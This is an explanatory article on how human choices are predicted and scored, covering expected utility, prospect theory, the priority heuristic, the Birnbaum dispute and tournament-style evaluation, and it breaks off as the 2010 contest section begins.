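# Predicting human choices with simple rules and trained models instead of planning

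## What it takes to predict a choice, and how success is measured

A predictor is a model that takes a decision situation, such as a pair of lotteries or a chess position, and returns the probability that a person will choose each option. Researchers use predictors to compare theories of behaviour, and engineers want them for machines that have to work around people. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) describes engineers emailing cognitive scientists to ask for the latest model of human behaviour in a usable format, but no such model exists.

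In the standard theory of choice, a person chooses the best option. *Uncertainty and computational complexity* (Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski, 2018) summarises the statistician Leonard Savage's version, in which a rational person chooses as if they assigned a utility (a number for how good it is) to every outcome and a probability to every state of the world, then took the option with the highest average utility. Finding the option that scores best on some measure is called optimization, whatever the method. One method is search, or planning, which means working out the consequences of possible sequences of actions before choosing one.

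People have limited time and working memory, and they are prone to arithmetic mistakes. They are bounded agents, meaning decision makers whose limits keep them from reliably finding the best option. They often use heuristics, simple rules that ignore some of the available information. It is therefore unclear whether a model must do as much optimization as an ideal chooser to predict their choices, or almost none.

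### Solving, copying and fitting

A classic example comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971), in which a player wants to guess a chess computer's next move. If the player knows the program, they can predict the move by following its instructions step by step, which Dennett called the design stance. If the program is unknown or too long to follow, the player can work out the best move and assume that the computer will find it too. Dennett called this the intentional stance. The player could also trace the electrical signals through the machine, but Dennett thought that hopeless in practice. By 1971 the best programs had become too complex even for their designers to follow, so he judged that an opponent's best hope was to look for the best move.

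The design stance predicts a choice by copying the agent's procedure, and the intentional stance does so by solving the agent's problem. A third way is to collect situations together with the choices people made in them, and fit a model that maps situations to choices. This requires knowing neither the procedure nor the goals. Dennett described something similar in an aside about people whose behaviour makes no sense as the pursuit of goals, saying that an observer with enough evidence about their patterns of response can use those patterns to predict what they will do.

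A small packing problem shows how following a simple rule differs from finding the best solution. A knapsack holds a weight of 10. Item A weighs 6 and is worth 10, while items B and C each weigh 5 and are worth 8. Someone who picks the item with the most value per unit of weight takes A, at 1.67, over B and C, at 1.6. Neither B nor C fits in the remaining capacity of 4, so the person ends with a value of 10. The best packing is B and C together, which fills the knapsack exactly and is worth 16.

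To forecast this person's choice by solving the problem, a predictor has to consider the eight possible subsets of the items, discard the three that weigh too much, and compare the rest. It arrives at B and C, which is the best solution but not what this person chooses. Copying the person's rule takes three divisions, a comparison, and a check on whether anything else fits. This gives the forecast A without revealing that a total of 16 was available. A fitted model uses records of earlier choices instead. If 70 of 100 earlier people took A alone and 30 took B and C, it returns 0.7 and 0.3 without any arithmetic on weights. For a packing problem that nobody has faced before, it needs a mapping that carries over from other problems, perhaps one based on each item's value per weight. Most of the effort then goes into gathering data and training before the forecast.

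This matters little with three items, but each added item doubles the number of subsets, and 40 items have more than a trillion. Applying the rule of taking the item with the best ratio first still requires only 40 divisions and a sort.

### The hardness argument

The knapsack problem is NP-hard. No known method solves every instance of such a problem in a running time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A short argument shows that the agent's predictor faces the same difficulty as the agent.

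1. Suppose an agent always picks the best packing, however many items there are. (Assume for simplicity that each instance has only one best packing.)
2. Suppose a predictor names this agent's choice correctly on every instance.
3. Give the predictor any instance and read off the forecast. The forecast matches the agent's choice, and the agent's choice is the best packing.
4. The predictor is therefore itself a method for solving the knapsack problem. It cannot be quicker than the quickest method there is, and if no quick method exists, no quick predictor exists either.

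The argument applies to any predictor, whatever its internal design, including a hand-written program or a neural network trained on a billion of the agent's past choices.

Bossaerts and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the decision maker. They argue that choices that fit an intractable model on every instance are solutions to an intractable problem, and that something must have produced those solutions. They therefore reject a common reply to worries about computation, which is that people only choose *as if* they maximized expected utility and the theory makes no claim about what goes on in their heads. Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2018), in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of "as if"-explanations*, examined the five most sensible readings of "as if" in the literature and found none that avoids this problem. They conclude that a rational explanation of behaviour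 has to posit something tractable.

If nobody can optimize perfectly across all instances of a hard problem, then nobody is the agent in step 1, and people look easier to predict. A predictor that knows a bounded agent's program and inputs can simply run the program, so prediction takes no more computation than the agent's own thinking did. Sometimes it takes far less. For example, a shopper who deliberates for an hour but always buys the most familiar brand can be predicted in a second. But such a shortcut may not exist, and knowing the program and inputs is a demanding requirement. The inputs include whatever the person happened to notice and remember, and inferring the program from behaviour is a different and possibly harder task than running it.

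### What the argument leaves open

NP-hardness describes a problem's worst instances. Many other instances are easy, and people do better on them. In *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, Murawski and Bossaerts (2016) gave 20 people eight knapsack problems each, with two attempts per problem and four minutes per attempt. They graded the problems by Sahni-*k*, the smallest number of items that someone must choose by trial and error before the best-ratio rule, applied to the rest, completes the best packing. The example with A, B and C has a *k* of 1. The rule fails on its own, but if someone puts B in first, A no longer fits and the rule adds C. People succeeded less often as *k* rose, and success rates on individual problems ranged from under 3% to 74%.

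A predictor's success depends as much on what it is used to predict as on the instance. In that experiment people reached the maximum value in 37.4% of attempts, so predicting that they would always reach it would have been wrong more often than right. Yet their packings were worth 97.4% of the maximum on average, against 85.3% for a randomly filled knapsack. The same assumption would therefore have predicted the value they obtained to within a few per cent on average.

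When a question has a yes-or-no answer, a yes can be easier to verify than a no. *The neural dynamics associated with computational complexity*, a brain-imaging study of 20 people solving knapsack problems, built this asymmetry into its design. In the example, anyone who is shown B and C can confirm with two sums that a packing worth at least 15 exists. Showing that no packing is worth at least 17 means ruling out every packing, which may take very long on large problems. Predicting an ideal agent's answers involves the same asymmetry.

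Finally, the argument concerns a predictor that is right on *every* instance. A predictor that is right on 95% of the cases people actually meet may need little computation, because the hard cases may be rare. But its average accuracy depends on which cases it is tested on, and can fall sharply on problems chosen for their difficulty.

Copying the procedure people use to choose is also difficult, because procedures differ between people and one must first work out whose to copy. In Murawski and Bossaerts's knapsack experiment, participants tended to start with the items of highest value per weight, as in the simple rule, and then search for improvements. They rarely removed a wrong item they had put in early. Beyond these tendencies, they had little in common. Each participant visited on average 3.6% of the possible packings, while the group as a whole visited 42.1%, and the experimenters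 found no single heuristic that captured everyone's approach.

### Rationality, regularities and simulation

Given these difficulties, the main argument for predicting people's choices by assuming they are rational is that it requires little information. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes a predictor who treats the person as a rational agent, works out what they ought to believe given their situation and what they ought to want, and predicts that they will act to get it. The predictor first assumes perfect rationality, then revises downward as the evidence requires. In Dennett's example, someone who overhears one end of a phone call about a boss coming to dinner and a bottle of wine to pick up can predict that a car will arrive within the hour carrying two people and a bottle. Predicting this from physics alone would require calculating every braking and turn on the way.

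Here the shortcut is to assume that the agent is rational. This takes much less work than copying a person's brain, and it works in situations nobody has recorded before. But its predictions are coarse. Dennett concedes that it cannot predict exactly when a stock trader will buy, or which chess move a player will make when several are good. In a typical position it narrows dozens of legal moves down to perhaps half a dozen. The earlier essay adds that the method fails when the predictor is worse than the agent at finding the best move.

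Inverse planning infers which goals would make a person's actions sensible, then predicts the next action by planning toward those goals. Some recent versions assume that the planner can think only a limited amount. Inverse reinforcement learning, a closely related method in machine learning, estimates the rewards behind the behaviour and derives a policy from them. *Modeling Human Behavior* (Fuchs, Passarella and Conti, 2022) contrasts this with imitation learning, which goes straight from situations to actions.

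Assuming that people maximize something is of little use for predicting their choices unless one also restricts what that something might be. *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference* (2012) recounts a theorem about a buyer who picks the best affordable bundle under some utility function that rises with the amount of each good. If nothing more is known about the buyer, no algorithm, however slow, can guarantee useful predictions from a finite number of observed purchases for every distribution they might come from. For simple families of utility functions, a modest number of observations is enough.

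Some researchers have also tried to build the limits into the theory of rationality. A theory can penalize the agent for computing, or cap how much it can compute, for instance by treating it as a machine with a fixed number of internal states; *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) explores both. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* optimizes programs instead of actions, so the ideal is the best program an agent could run. This brings solving the decision problem closer to copying the agent, although a predictor that had to find the best program itself might do more work than the original problem required. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science*, suggests that an optimal model can be useful even when it predicts badly, because systematic gaps between it and observed behaviour can reveal previously unknown limits.

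Researchers who predict choices from regularities in behavior doubt that inferring people's goals first is worth the effort. Erev and Roth (2007), in *Multi-agent learning and the descriptive value of simple models*, argue that "foresight-free" models, which don't look ahead, predict how people learn in some multi-agent settings surprisingly well. Such a model keeps a score for each action and updates it after each payoff. If an action has a score of 50, just paid 100, and the model gives the newest payoff a weight of 0.25, the score becomes 0.75 × 50 + 0.25 × 100 = 62.5. The model predicts that people are more likely to choose actions with higher scores.

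The weakness of predicting from regularities is that they may not carry over to new settings. Ho and Griffiths say that a forward model, their term for a model that predicts behaviour from a situation, should be accurate and should generalize to contexts it was not built for. Expected utility theory can be applied in any context but is often wrong. A catalogue of heuristics and biases can be accurate in individual cases, but it is hard to know which entry applies in a new setting. Trained networks can predict better than both where data are plentiful, but may do poorly in a neighbouring domain.

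Another worry is that fitting stops being easy when pushed far enough. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) argues that a language model trained to predict the next word of human text can need more ability than the people who wrote it, because no law limits a predictor to the intelligence of what it predicts. For example, if a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes, the writer only had to pick the primes and multiply them, which is easy. A predictor that sees the product first has to factor it. Similarly, it takes considerable skill to know someone well enough to predict which mistake they will make, even though making the mistake takes none.

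This is compatible with the claim that predicting a bounded agent takes no more computation than running it, because that claim assumes the predictor has the same information as the agent. Here, the writer started with the primes and the predictor did not have them. If the primes were printed first, the product would be easy to predict. In a typical lottery experiment, the predictor gets roughly the same information as the participant, namely the payoffs and the probabilities. It lacks the participant's mood and personal history, but it can account for that uncertainty by assigning a probability to each choice.

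Some go further and argue that a good enough predictor of agents must contain something that works like an agent. One comment on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* argues that prediction is possible without simulation, but that the more revealing the prediction has to be, the more closely the predictor's workings must correspond to a simulation. Others objected that the post compares a task (predicting text) with a level of performance (being human), and that what a training objective rewards is weak evidence of what a model of realistic size will achieve. Yudkowsky answered that he meant the post only to rebut the idea that imitation caps ability at the human level.

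Only the graded version is relevant to human choices, and it can be tested against evidence. If it is right, predictors that do no search should do well on coarse or easy forecasts but worse than predictors that search when the choice depends on a long calculation, as strong chess players' moves often do.

### Scoring a forecast

Models of choice most often predict the choice rate, which is the share of people who choose an option, or the share of repeated trials in which it is chosen. The most common measure of accuracy is the mean squared error (MSE). Suppose a model predicts choice rates of 0.70 and 0.40 in two problems, and the observed rates are 0.60 and 0.45. The predictions are off by 0.10 and 0.05, the squares of these errors are 0.01 and 0.0025, and the MSE is the average of the squares, 0.00625.

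Researchers often score predictions of single choices with the negative log-likelihood, or NLL. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the option the person chose, and lower is better. A forecast of 50% for each of two options always scores 0.693, which is −ln(0.5). A forecast of 80% for one option scores 0.223 if the person chooses that option and 1.609 if they choose the other. If people choose the favoured option 80% of the time, the average is 0.500.

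This measure penalizes overconfidence heavily. A model that gives the same option a probability of 0.99 averages about 0.93, much worse than the coin flip. Move-matching accuracy, which chess researchers use, is the share of positions in which the model's top move is the one the human played. It does not penalize overconfidence, so the forecasts of 0.8 and 0.99 would both score 80%.

### A crowd's choice rate and one person's next act

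A model can predict a population's choice rate exactly and still predict individual choices poorly. If 60% of people choose option A and the model predicts 0.6, its squared error against the choice rate is zero. But if each person's choice is coded as 1 for A and 0 for the alternative, the prediction is off by 0.4 for 60% of people and by 0.6 for the other 40%, so its mean squared error is 0.24. No forecast has a lower expected squared error when nothing else is known about the person. Mean squared errors measured against choice rates and against individual choices are therefore on different scales and can't be compared directly.

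Even choice rates are somewhat noisy, because experiments sample a limited number of people. If the true rate is 0.5 and 25 people take part, the squared difference between the observed and true rates averages 0.01, so a model that predicts the true rate exactly would still have an MSE of about 0.01. With 2,500 people that error falls to 0.0001, but the next person's choice is just as uncertain as before.

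Erev, Roth and colleagues (2007), in *Learning and equilibrium as useful approximations*, found a way to put a model's error into units that people can grasp. Their equivalent number of observations, or ENO, is the number of people one would have to observe in a situation before their average behaviour predicted the next person as well as the model does. Let S² be the variance between individuals facing the same problem, and M the model's mean squared error against individuals. The average of *m* other people has an expected squared error of S² + S²/*m*: the next person's own variability, plus the error that comes from having watched only *m* people. Setting this equal to M and solving for *m* gives

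ENO = S² / (M − S²).

Their experiment used two-player games in which one player's gain was the other's loss. Each player had two actions, the payoffs were drawn at random, and each fixed pair played one game 500 times for 4 cents a win. The experimenters tuned the learning models on 30 games and tested them on 10 new ones, each played by nine pairs. For the first 100 rounds, S² was 0.03204 and a simple running-score reinforcement-learning model had an M of 0.03290. 0.03204 / (0.03290 − 0.03204) is about 37, so the model was about as informative as watching 37 other pairs play.

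Equilibrium did much worse. It is the solver's forecast for a game, in which each player mixes the two actions in such proportions that neither could gain by changing. Its M was 0.0750, which gives an ENO of 0.74, so a single observed pair predicted better. In the last 100 rounds, when players were experienced, equilibrium's ENO rose to 1.36. The ENO of another learning model, normalized fictitious play, which also takes account of what the action not chosen would have paid, rose from 7 to 107. The comparison is somewhat uneven because equilibrium has no adjustable parameters and the learning models have several, but testing on new games guards against overfitting. A five-parameter model fitted the 30 tuning games more closely than the reinforcement model (0.0211 against 0.0223) but predicted the new games slightly less well (0.0284 against 0.0274).

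The ENO can also be used to combine a model's prediction with data. After *m* observations, the model should get a weight of about ENO / (ENO + *m*), so a model with an ENO of 37 pairs should still get 80% of the weight after nine pairs have played. The ENO depends on the population as well as the model. Where people behave nearly alike, each observation is very informative, so even an excellent model has a low ENO. If S² in those first 100 rounds had been 0.001, the same reinforcement model with the same bias would have had an ENO of about 1.2.

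### How much there was to predict

A predictor's error means little unless we know the lowest error possible. The noise ceiling is the best accuracy that any predictor could reach, given that people's choices are partly random. Even a person's own earlier answer doesn't reliably predict their next one. In the knapsack experiment, 31.2% of the participants who solved a problem at the first attempt failed on the same problem at the second.

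The best score a predictor can reach depends on the information it has. *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* (2017) compares planets, whose motion follows closely from a few measured quantities, with stock prices, which past prices do little to explain. Choices can become less like stock prices and more like planetary motion when the predictor has more information. Suppose half of a group always takes option A and the other half always takes B, so nobody chooses randomly. If the predictor has no information that distinguishes the people, its best possible NLL is 0.693, the same as for a coin flip. With each person's previous choice, the best possible NLL is zero.

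For this reason *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) separates two sources of error that call for different remedies. Irreducible error remains even for the best rule based on the measured features, and only new features will lower it. The rest comes from regularities that the model leaves out, and a better model can capture them with the features already to hand. Completeness measures how far a model has got with that second part:

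completeness = (baseline error − model error) / (baseline error − best attainable error).

The baseline is a naive rule. For predicting the price people put on a lottery, *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) suggests using the lottery's expected value. In the earlier example, the coin-flip baseline has an NLL of 0.693 and the best attainable score is 0.500. A model that scores 0.550 improves on the baseline by 0.143 out of a possible 0.193, so its completeness is 0.74. With a better baseline that scored 0.600, the same model's completeness would be only 0.50. Completeness figures from different studies can therefore be compared only if the studies use comparable baselines.

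The best attainable error is usually also unknown. Researchers often estimate it by training a flexible machine-learning model on a lot of data. If that model's error is higher than the best attainable error, every theory measured against it looks more complete than it is.

A model can also score highly because it is flexible enough to fit almost any data. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore pairs completeness with restrictiveness. *Theory as data compression* (2026) describes the test as generating artificial datasets from a set of conceivable behaviours and measuring how closely the model can approximate them. A theory that fits real choices well but artificial ones badly has captured something about people, while one that fits both equally well may score well because of its flexibility.

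## Utility theory, prospect theory and simple rules, 1944 to 2008

Expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice, predicts that a person will take the option with the highest average utility. For outcomes *x* with probabilities *p* and utilities u(*x*), that average is:

EU = Σ *p* · u(*x*).

The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that people choose the option with the highest expected utility, and that utility rises more and more slowly as the amount of money grows. This would explain why someone might prefer a sure 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, even though the gamble pays 3,200 on average. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern revived the theory by showing that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain consistency axioms chooses as though they were maximizing expected utility.

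Few people multiply utilities by probabilities before they buy insurance. The economist Milton Friedman argued in a 1953 essay that this doesn't matter, because a theory should be judged by whether its predictions come true. One of his examples was an expert billiard player. An observer can predict the player's shots by assuming that the player solves the equations of motion, although the player doesn't. The computational objection to such as-if arguments is weak for simple lotteries, because comparing two lotteries with a few outcomes each takes only a few sums. For these choices, Friedman's defence depends on how accurate the predictions are.

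Herbert Simon, who worked in economics and psychology, thought that limits on calculation change what people choose, so a model without those limits will often predict the wrong choice. In the 1950s he proposed that people satisfice. They set an aspiration level, a standard for what is good enough, then look at the options one at a time and take the first that meets it. Someone selling a house might accept the first offer above a certain price without estimating what later buyers would pay.

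### A reversal that expected utility cannot produce

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published two problems that distinguish these theories. In the high-odds problem, people chose between 3,000 for sure and 4,000 with probability 0.80, and 80% chose the sure 3,000. In the low-odds problem, they chose between 3,000 with probability 0.25 and 4,000 with probability 0.20, and 65% chose the 4,000.

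Expected utility theory allows either choice in each problem, but not this combination. With the utility of winning nothing set at zero, taking the sure 3,000 means that u(3,000) is more than 0.80 × u(4,000), so the ratio u(3,000)/u(4,000) is above 0.80. Preferring the 4,000 in the low-odds problem means that 0.20 × u(4,000) is more than 0.25 × u(3,000), so the same ratio is below 0.80. No utility function can meet both conditions. If utility is the square root of the money, for example, the 3,000 option has the higher expected utility in both the high-odds problem (54.8 against 50.6) and the low-odds problem (13.7 against 12.6).

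The theory still fails if people have different utilities. Leaving ties aside, everyone who takes the sure 3,000 should also take the 25% chance of 3,000, so the two shares should be about equal. They were 80% and 35%. Random mistakes could move a majority towards 50%, but they would turn it into a minority only if people made them more than half the time.

These choices violate the independence axiom, under which anything two options have in common should not affect the choice between them. The low-odds problem is the high-odds problem preceded by a draw that ends the game with no prize 75% of the time. That draw is the same for both options, yet it changed what most people chose. The economist Maurice Allais had described a similar reversal in 1953. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) found another among 156 money managers at a workshop, who considered prizes of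 up to $75,000 that depended on the next day's movement in the Dow Jones index. When a payment shared by both options was changed, 53% of them made choices that violated the axiom.

Satisficing predicts a choice in only one of the two problems. *The Dynamics of Decision Making in Risky Choice* describes a version for gambles in which a person takes the first gamble whose outcomes are all adequate. If adequate means at least 2,500, the sure 3,000 passes and the 80% gamble fails, because it might pay nothing. In the low-odds problem, both options might pay nothing, so both fail and the rule gives no prediction. If the person lowers the standard to zero, both pass, and the person takes whichever they look at first.

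### Cumulative prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky's response was prospect theory, which keeps the multiplying and adding but changes what goes into it. People value gains and losses measured from a reference point instead of their total wealth, and they replace each probability with a decision weight. The 1992 version, cumulative prospect theory, has these formulas:

- v(*x*) = *x*^0.88 for gains, and v(*x*) = −2.25 × (−*x*)^0.88 for losses.
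- w(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ), where γ is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

The numbers are medians from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who chose repeatedly between gambles and sure amounts over three one-hour sessions. The factor of 2.25 gives losses more weight than gains. The students typically wanted a possible win of about $202 before they would accept an even chance of losing $100.

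"Cumulative" refers to how the weights work when there are several prizes. Take a gamble with a 10% chance of 100, a 20% chance of 50 and otherwise nothing. The prize of 100 gets a weight of w(0.10), which is 0.186. The prize of 50 gets the weight for winning at least 50 minus the weight for winning more than 50, which is w(0.30) − w(0.10), or 0.132. The larger prize gets more weight even though it is half as likely. In the original version, each probability was weighted separately, so the theory could predict that people would choose an option that was worse in every respect. To prevent this, Kahneman and Tversky had to assume that people discard such options beforehand.

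Each option has only one prize, so the prize's weight is w(*p*). The weights for probabilities of 0.80, 0.25 and 0.20 are 0.607, 0.291 and 0.261. The values of 4,000 and 3,000 are about 1,478 and 1,148.

| Option | Weight × value | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 for sure | 1 × 1,148 | 1,148 |
| 4,000 at 80% | 0.607 × 1,478 | 898 |
| 3,000 at 25% | 0.291 × 1,148 | 334 |
| 4,000 at 20% | 0.261 × 1,478 | 386 |

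Prospect theory predicts both majority choices correctly because lowering a probability from 100% to 80% cuts its weight by 39%, while lowering it from 25% to 20% cuts the weight by only about 10%. In expected utility theory, both changes cut the weight by 20%.

Modellers convert these totals into choice probabilities using a rule under which a bigger gap between the options means a more lopsided choice rate. A common one is the logistic curve, which is S-shaped. If its steepness is set so that the gap of 250 in the high-odds problem gives the observed 80%, the gap of 52 in the low-odds problem gives 57%, compared with an observed 65%.

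### Take-the-best and the case for ignoring information

Cumulative prospect theory has five adjustable numbers and uses every payoff and probability. Psychologists in Simon's tradition asked whether people need that much information to choose, and whether researchers need it to predict those choices. In 1996 Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein proposed take-the-best, a rule for guessing which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which city has more inhabitants. The person checks cues in order of reliability, perhaps starting with whether either city is the national capital, then guesses from the first cue that distinguishes the cities and ignores the rest.

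Ignoring cues can make guesses more accurate. In a 1999 comparison across 20 datasets, Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein fitted take-the-best and multiple regression, which weights and adds all the cues, to half of each dataset. Regression was right 77% of the time on that half, and take-the-best 75%. On the other half, take-the-best was right 71% of the time and regression 68%. Regression had overfitted, meaning it had been fitted partly to chance patterns in the sample.

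Statisticians describe this as a trade-off between bias, the error that comes from a model's fixed assumptions, and variance, the error that comes from estimating its adjustable parts on limited data. Suppose the true rate at which people choose an option is 0.50. A fixed forecast of 0.60 is biased and has a squared error of 0.01 however much data there is. Averaging the choices of ten people has no bias, but its expected squared error is 0.025, so the fixed forecast is more accurate on average. With 100 people, the average's expected squared error falls to 0.0025, below that of the fixed forecast. The case for simple models is therefore strongest when data are scarce.

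Gigerenzer (2008) argues that heuristics are not always second-best and that people don't use them only because their minds are limited. But a rule that works well for guessing the sizes of cities may not predict people's choices well, because people may use a different rule. The overfitting argument also applies to researchers' models of choice, including the five-parameter learning model in Erev and colleagues' games.

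### The priority heuristic

Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2006), in *The Priority Heuristic*, adapted the structure of take-the-best from guesses about facts to choices between gambles. For two gambles with no losses and at most two outcomes each, the rule is:

1. Compare the minimum gains. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest gain on offer, choose the gamble with the higher minimum. (Round the tenth to the nearest of 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and so on.)
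2. Otherwise compare the probabilities of those minimum gains. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, choose the gamble where the minimum is less likely.
3. Otherwise choose the gamble with the higher maximum gain.

In the high-odds problem, the minimum gains are 3,000 and 0. A tenth of the largest gain is 400, which rounds to a threshold of 500. The minimum gains differ by far more than that, so the heuristic stops there and predicts that people will choose the sure 3,000. In the low-odds problem, both minimum gains are 0, so the heuristic next compares the probabilities of winning nothing. These are 0.75 and 0.80, and the 5-point gap is too small to settle the choice. The heuristic then compares the maximum gains and predicts the gamble offering 4,000 over the one offering 3,000. Both predictions match the majority choice, and neither requires weighting the gains or probabilities.

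The three psychologists took the order of the steps mostly from earlier findings, such as people's tendency to avoid risk when they stand to gain. To decide the order of steps 2 and 3, they gave 41 students in Linz four problems in which both gambles had the same minimum gain, but one offered a better chance of winning and the other a bigger prize. On average, 81% chose the gamble with the better chance. The psychologists set the threshold at a tenth because people in the West count in tens, rather than fitting it to data.

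Prospect theory still optimizes, because it computes a score for each option and picks the highest. The priority heuristic compares options on one reason at a time and stops when a difference is large enough, without computing an overall score. Neither involves search, since the problem gives every payoff and probability and there are no later moves to consider. Both need very little computation, so the dispute between them is over which pattern people's choices follow.

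Because the heuristic gives gambles no overall score, its preferences can go in circles, which cannot happen in a model that gives each gamble a fixed value. In a 1969 experiment by Tversky, the first of five gambles offered $5.00 with probability 0.29, and each of the others offered 25 cents less than the one before with a slightly better chance, down to $4.00 with probability 0.46. The heuristic picks the bigger prize between neighbouring gambles, because their probabilities are too close to matter, but it picks the $4.00 gamble over the $5.00 one, because their probabilities differ by 17 percentage points. People did choose this way on average, preferring the bigger prize in 65% to 75% of choices between neighbours but in only 37% of choices between the first and last gambles.

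### Four contests

Brandstätter and colleagues tested the heuristic on 260 problems from four earlier studies. They compared it with cumulative prospect theory and two other models derived from expected utility. Security-potential/aspiration theory adds a person's chance of reaching a target, and the transfer-of-attention-exchange model, or TAX, makes an outcome's weight depend on its rank as well as its probability. To guard against overfitting, they predicted each set of problems with parameters that other researchers had estimated on different sets. The table gives the share of majority choices each model predicted correctly.

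| Problems | Priority heuristic | Prospect theory, parameters from other data | Prospect theory, fitted to the same data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 simple problems from 1979 | 100% | 50–71% | not available |
| 90 pairs of five-outcome lotteries | 87% | 67–87% | 87% |
| 56 choices between a gamble and a sure amount | 89% | 75–80% | 91% |
| 100 random pairs of two-outcome gambles | 85% | 75–89% | 99% |

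Over all the problems, the heuristic was right 87% of the time, security-potential/aspiration theory 79%, cumulative prospect theory 77% and TAX 69%.

The heuristic works best when the two options have equal or similar expected values, as they did in the first three sets. Nobody had designed these problems to favour the heuristic, and the inventors of competing models had chosen many of them. In one of the random pairs, people chose between 88 with probability 0.74 and 19 with probability 0.86. The heuristic stops at the 12-point difference in probability and picks the 19, but most people took the 88.

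Brandstätter and colleagues examined this using 450 more problems from another study, sorted by the ratio between the two options' expected values. Where the expected values were nearly equal, the heuristic was more accurate than every rival by at least 16 percentage points. Once one option's expected value was more than about twice the other's, the rivals were more accurate, and for the most lopsided quarter of problems the heuristic's accuracy was only slightly above 50%. In that quarter, picking the option with the higher expected value predicted people's choices as well as the more elaborate theories did.

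Counting majority choices also overstates the accuracy of a model that makes all-or-nothing forecasts. On Kahneman and Tversky's pair, the heuristic in effect predicts choice rates of 100% for the sure 3,000 and for the 4,000 at 20%. The observed rates were 80% and 65%, so its mean squared error is 0.081. A forecast of 50% for both has a lower error, 0.056. To predict choice rates, the heuristic must be supplemented with an account of how often people depart from it.

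### The dispute of 2008

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum, who had developed TAX, published a critique in 2008 and restated it in *Testing theories of risky decision making via critical tests* (Birnbaum, 2011). He reports that the ranking reverses when researchers estimate the models' parameters instead of fixing them in advance, and that it also reverses on other datasets. The critique has some merit. Prospect theory got 99% of the random pairs right when fitted to them and 75% to 89% with parameters from other studies. Overfitting is unlikely to explain much of that drop, because the fitted version had only two adjustable parameters for 100 problems. The people or tasks in the other studies may have been different, in which case using parameters from those studies puts the theory at a disadvantage.

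Birnbaum's main objection was to ranking models by overall accuracy at all. He prefers problems on which a theory must fail whatever its parameters. One pair of problems involves urns of 100 tickets:

- 90 tickets for $100 and 10 for $5, or 90 tickets for $50 and 10 for $20.
- 10 tickets for $100 and 90 for $5, or 10 tickets for $50 and 90 for $20.

The priority heuristic picks the urn with the $20 minimum both times, because the two minimums differ by $15, more than a tenth of the $100 top prize. Any rule that compares one attribute at a time must choose the same way in both problems, whatever its order and thresholds, because the probabilities are identical within each pair. But Birnbaum estimated that 63% of people truly preferred the $100 urn when its top prize was likely and the urn with the $20 minimum when it wasn't. They were apparently combining prizes with probabilities, as utility-style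 theories assume.

Birnbaum and others also looked for the circular preferences that the heuristic predicts and found few. In one study, perhaps 4% of participants showed them. The heuristic correctly predicted the most common choice in only 18 of 60 new problems, which is worse than guessing. Prospect theory also fails some tests. When one urn is at least as good as another at every prize level, but the tickets are split up so that this is hard to see, 60% to 70% of undergraduates pick the worse urn. Cumulative prospect theory can't explain this choice with any parameters.

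Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *Process Models Deserve Process Data*, questioned whether the heuristic describes how people reach their choices. They examined the order in which people look at information. The heuristic accounted for some of the variation in attention to outcomes, but people moved back and forth between an outcome and its probability much more than it implies, as they would if they were weighing each outcome by its probability. In the heuristic's favour, Brandstätter and colleagues had found that 121 students took slightly longer to choose when it needed three reasons than when it needed one. For two-outcome gambles, the medians were 10.1 and 9.3 seconds. However, problems that need only one reason may also be easier in other ways.

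Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig replied in *Postscript* (2008) that fitting a model's free parameters to data does not adequately test it, and that Birnbaum had not taken the distinction between fitting and prediction seriously. They also denied that the priority heuristic was meant to cover every choice. In their view, people draw on a toolbox of heuristics, first looking for an option that wins without conflict, for instance because the gambles are nearly alike in one respect and clearly different in another, and turning to the priority heuristic only if that fails. On the process data, they calculated that Johnson's measure would average 2.25 if half the participants compared reasons and half evaluated whole gambles, so values above 1 did not contradict their account.

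The toolbox reply explains the failures, but if each heuristic covers only some problems, a predictor also has to know which one a person will use. A modeller who chooses the heuristic after seeing the data has as much freedom as one who adjusts parameters. Brandstätter and colleagues accepted that the conditions for using each heuristic still had to be stated in advance, and said that their opponents had the same problem with parameters that change from study to study.

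Each camp had also chosen the problems on which it tested the heuristic. The heuristic did well on sets where expected values were mostly close and badly on sets that Birnbaum designed to expose its flaws, so neither score shows how it would do on a broad sample. Among later comparisons on wider sets, a version of prospect theory won one and BEAST, a quite different model, won others, as Agassi and Plonsky (2024) recount in *Beyond analytic bounds*.

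## Open prediction tournaments and the BEAST model, 2010 to 2018

By 2008 researchers had built many models of choice, most of them to explain a few anomalies, which are patterns in how people depart from the option with the highest expected value. Each model worked on the problems that had inspired it, but researchers had little guidance on which one to use for a new problem. To make this point, the economist Alvin Roth asked researchers who explained an anomaly to print a toll-free phone number with their paper, so that readers could call and ask when the model applied.

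*From Anomalies to Forecasts* (Erev, Ert and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an in-car device that rewards safe driving. Drivers read how the rewards work and then learn more from experience. The best models of choices from description differed from the best models of choices from experience, and it was unclear which to use for someone who had both a description and experience.

In a prediction tournament, the organisers publish people's choices on one set of problems, invite anyone to submit a model, and score the models on problems the entrants haven't seen. Entrants therefore can't adjust their models to fit the test results. Fitting one bigger model to all the known anomalies would have provided little evidence that the model was right, because a modeller who already knows the results can adjust it to reproduce almost any list of them.

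### The contests of 2010 and 2011

A 2010 contest covered choices between gambles, both from description and from experience. The models that best predicted choices between described gambles assumed very different mental processes from those that best predicted repeated choices with feedback.

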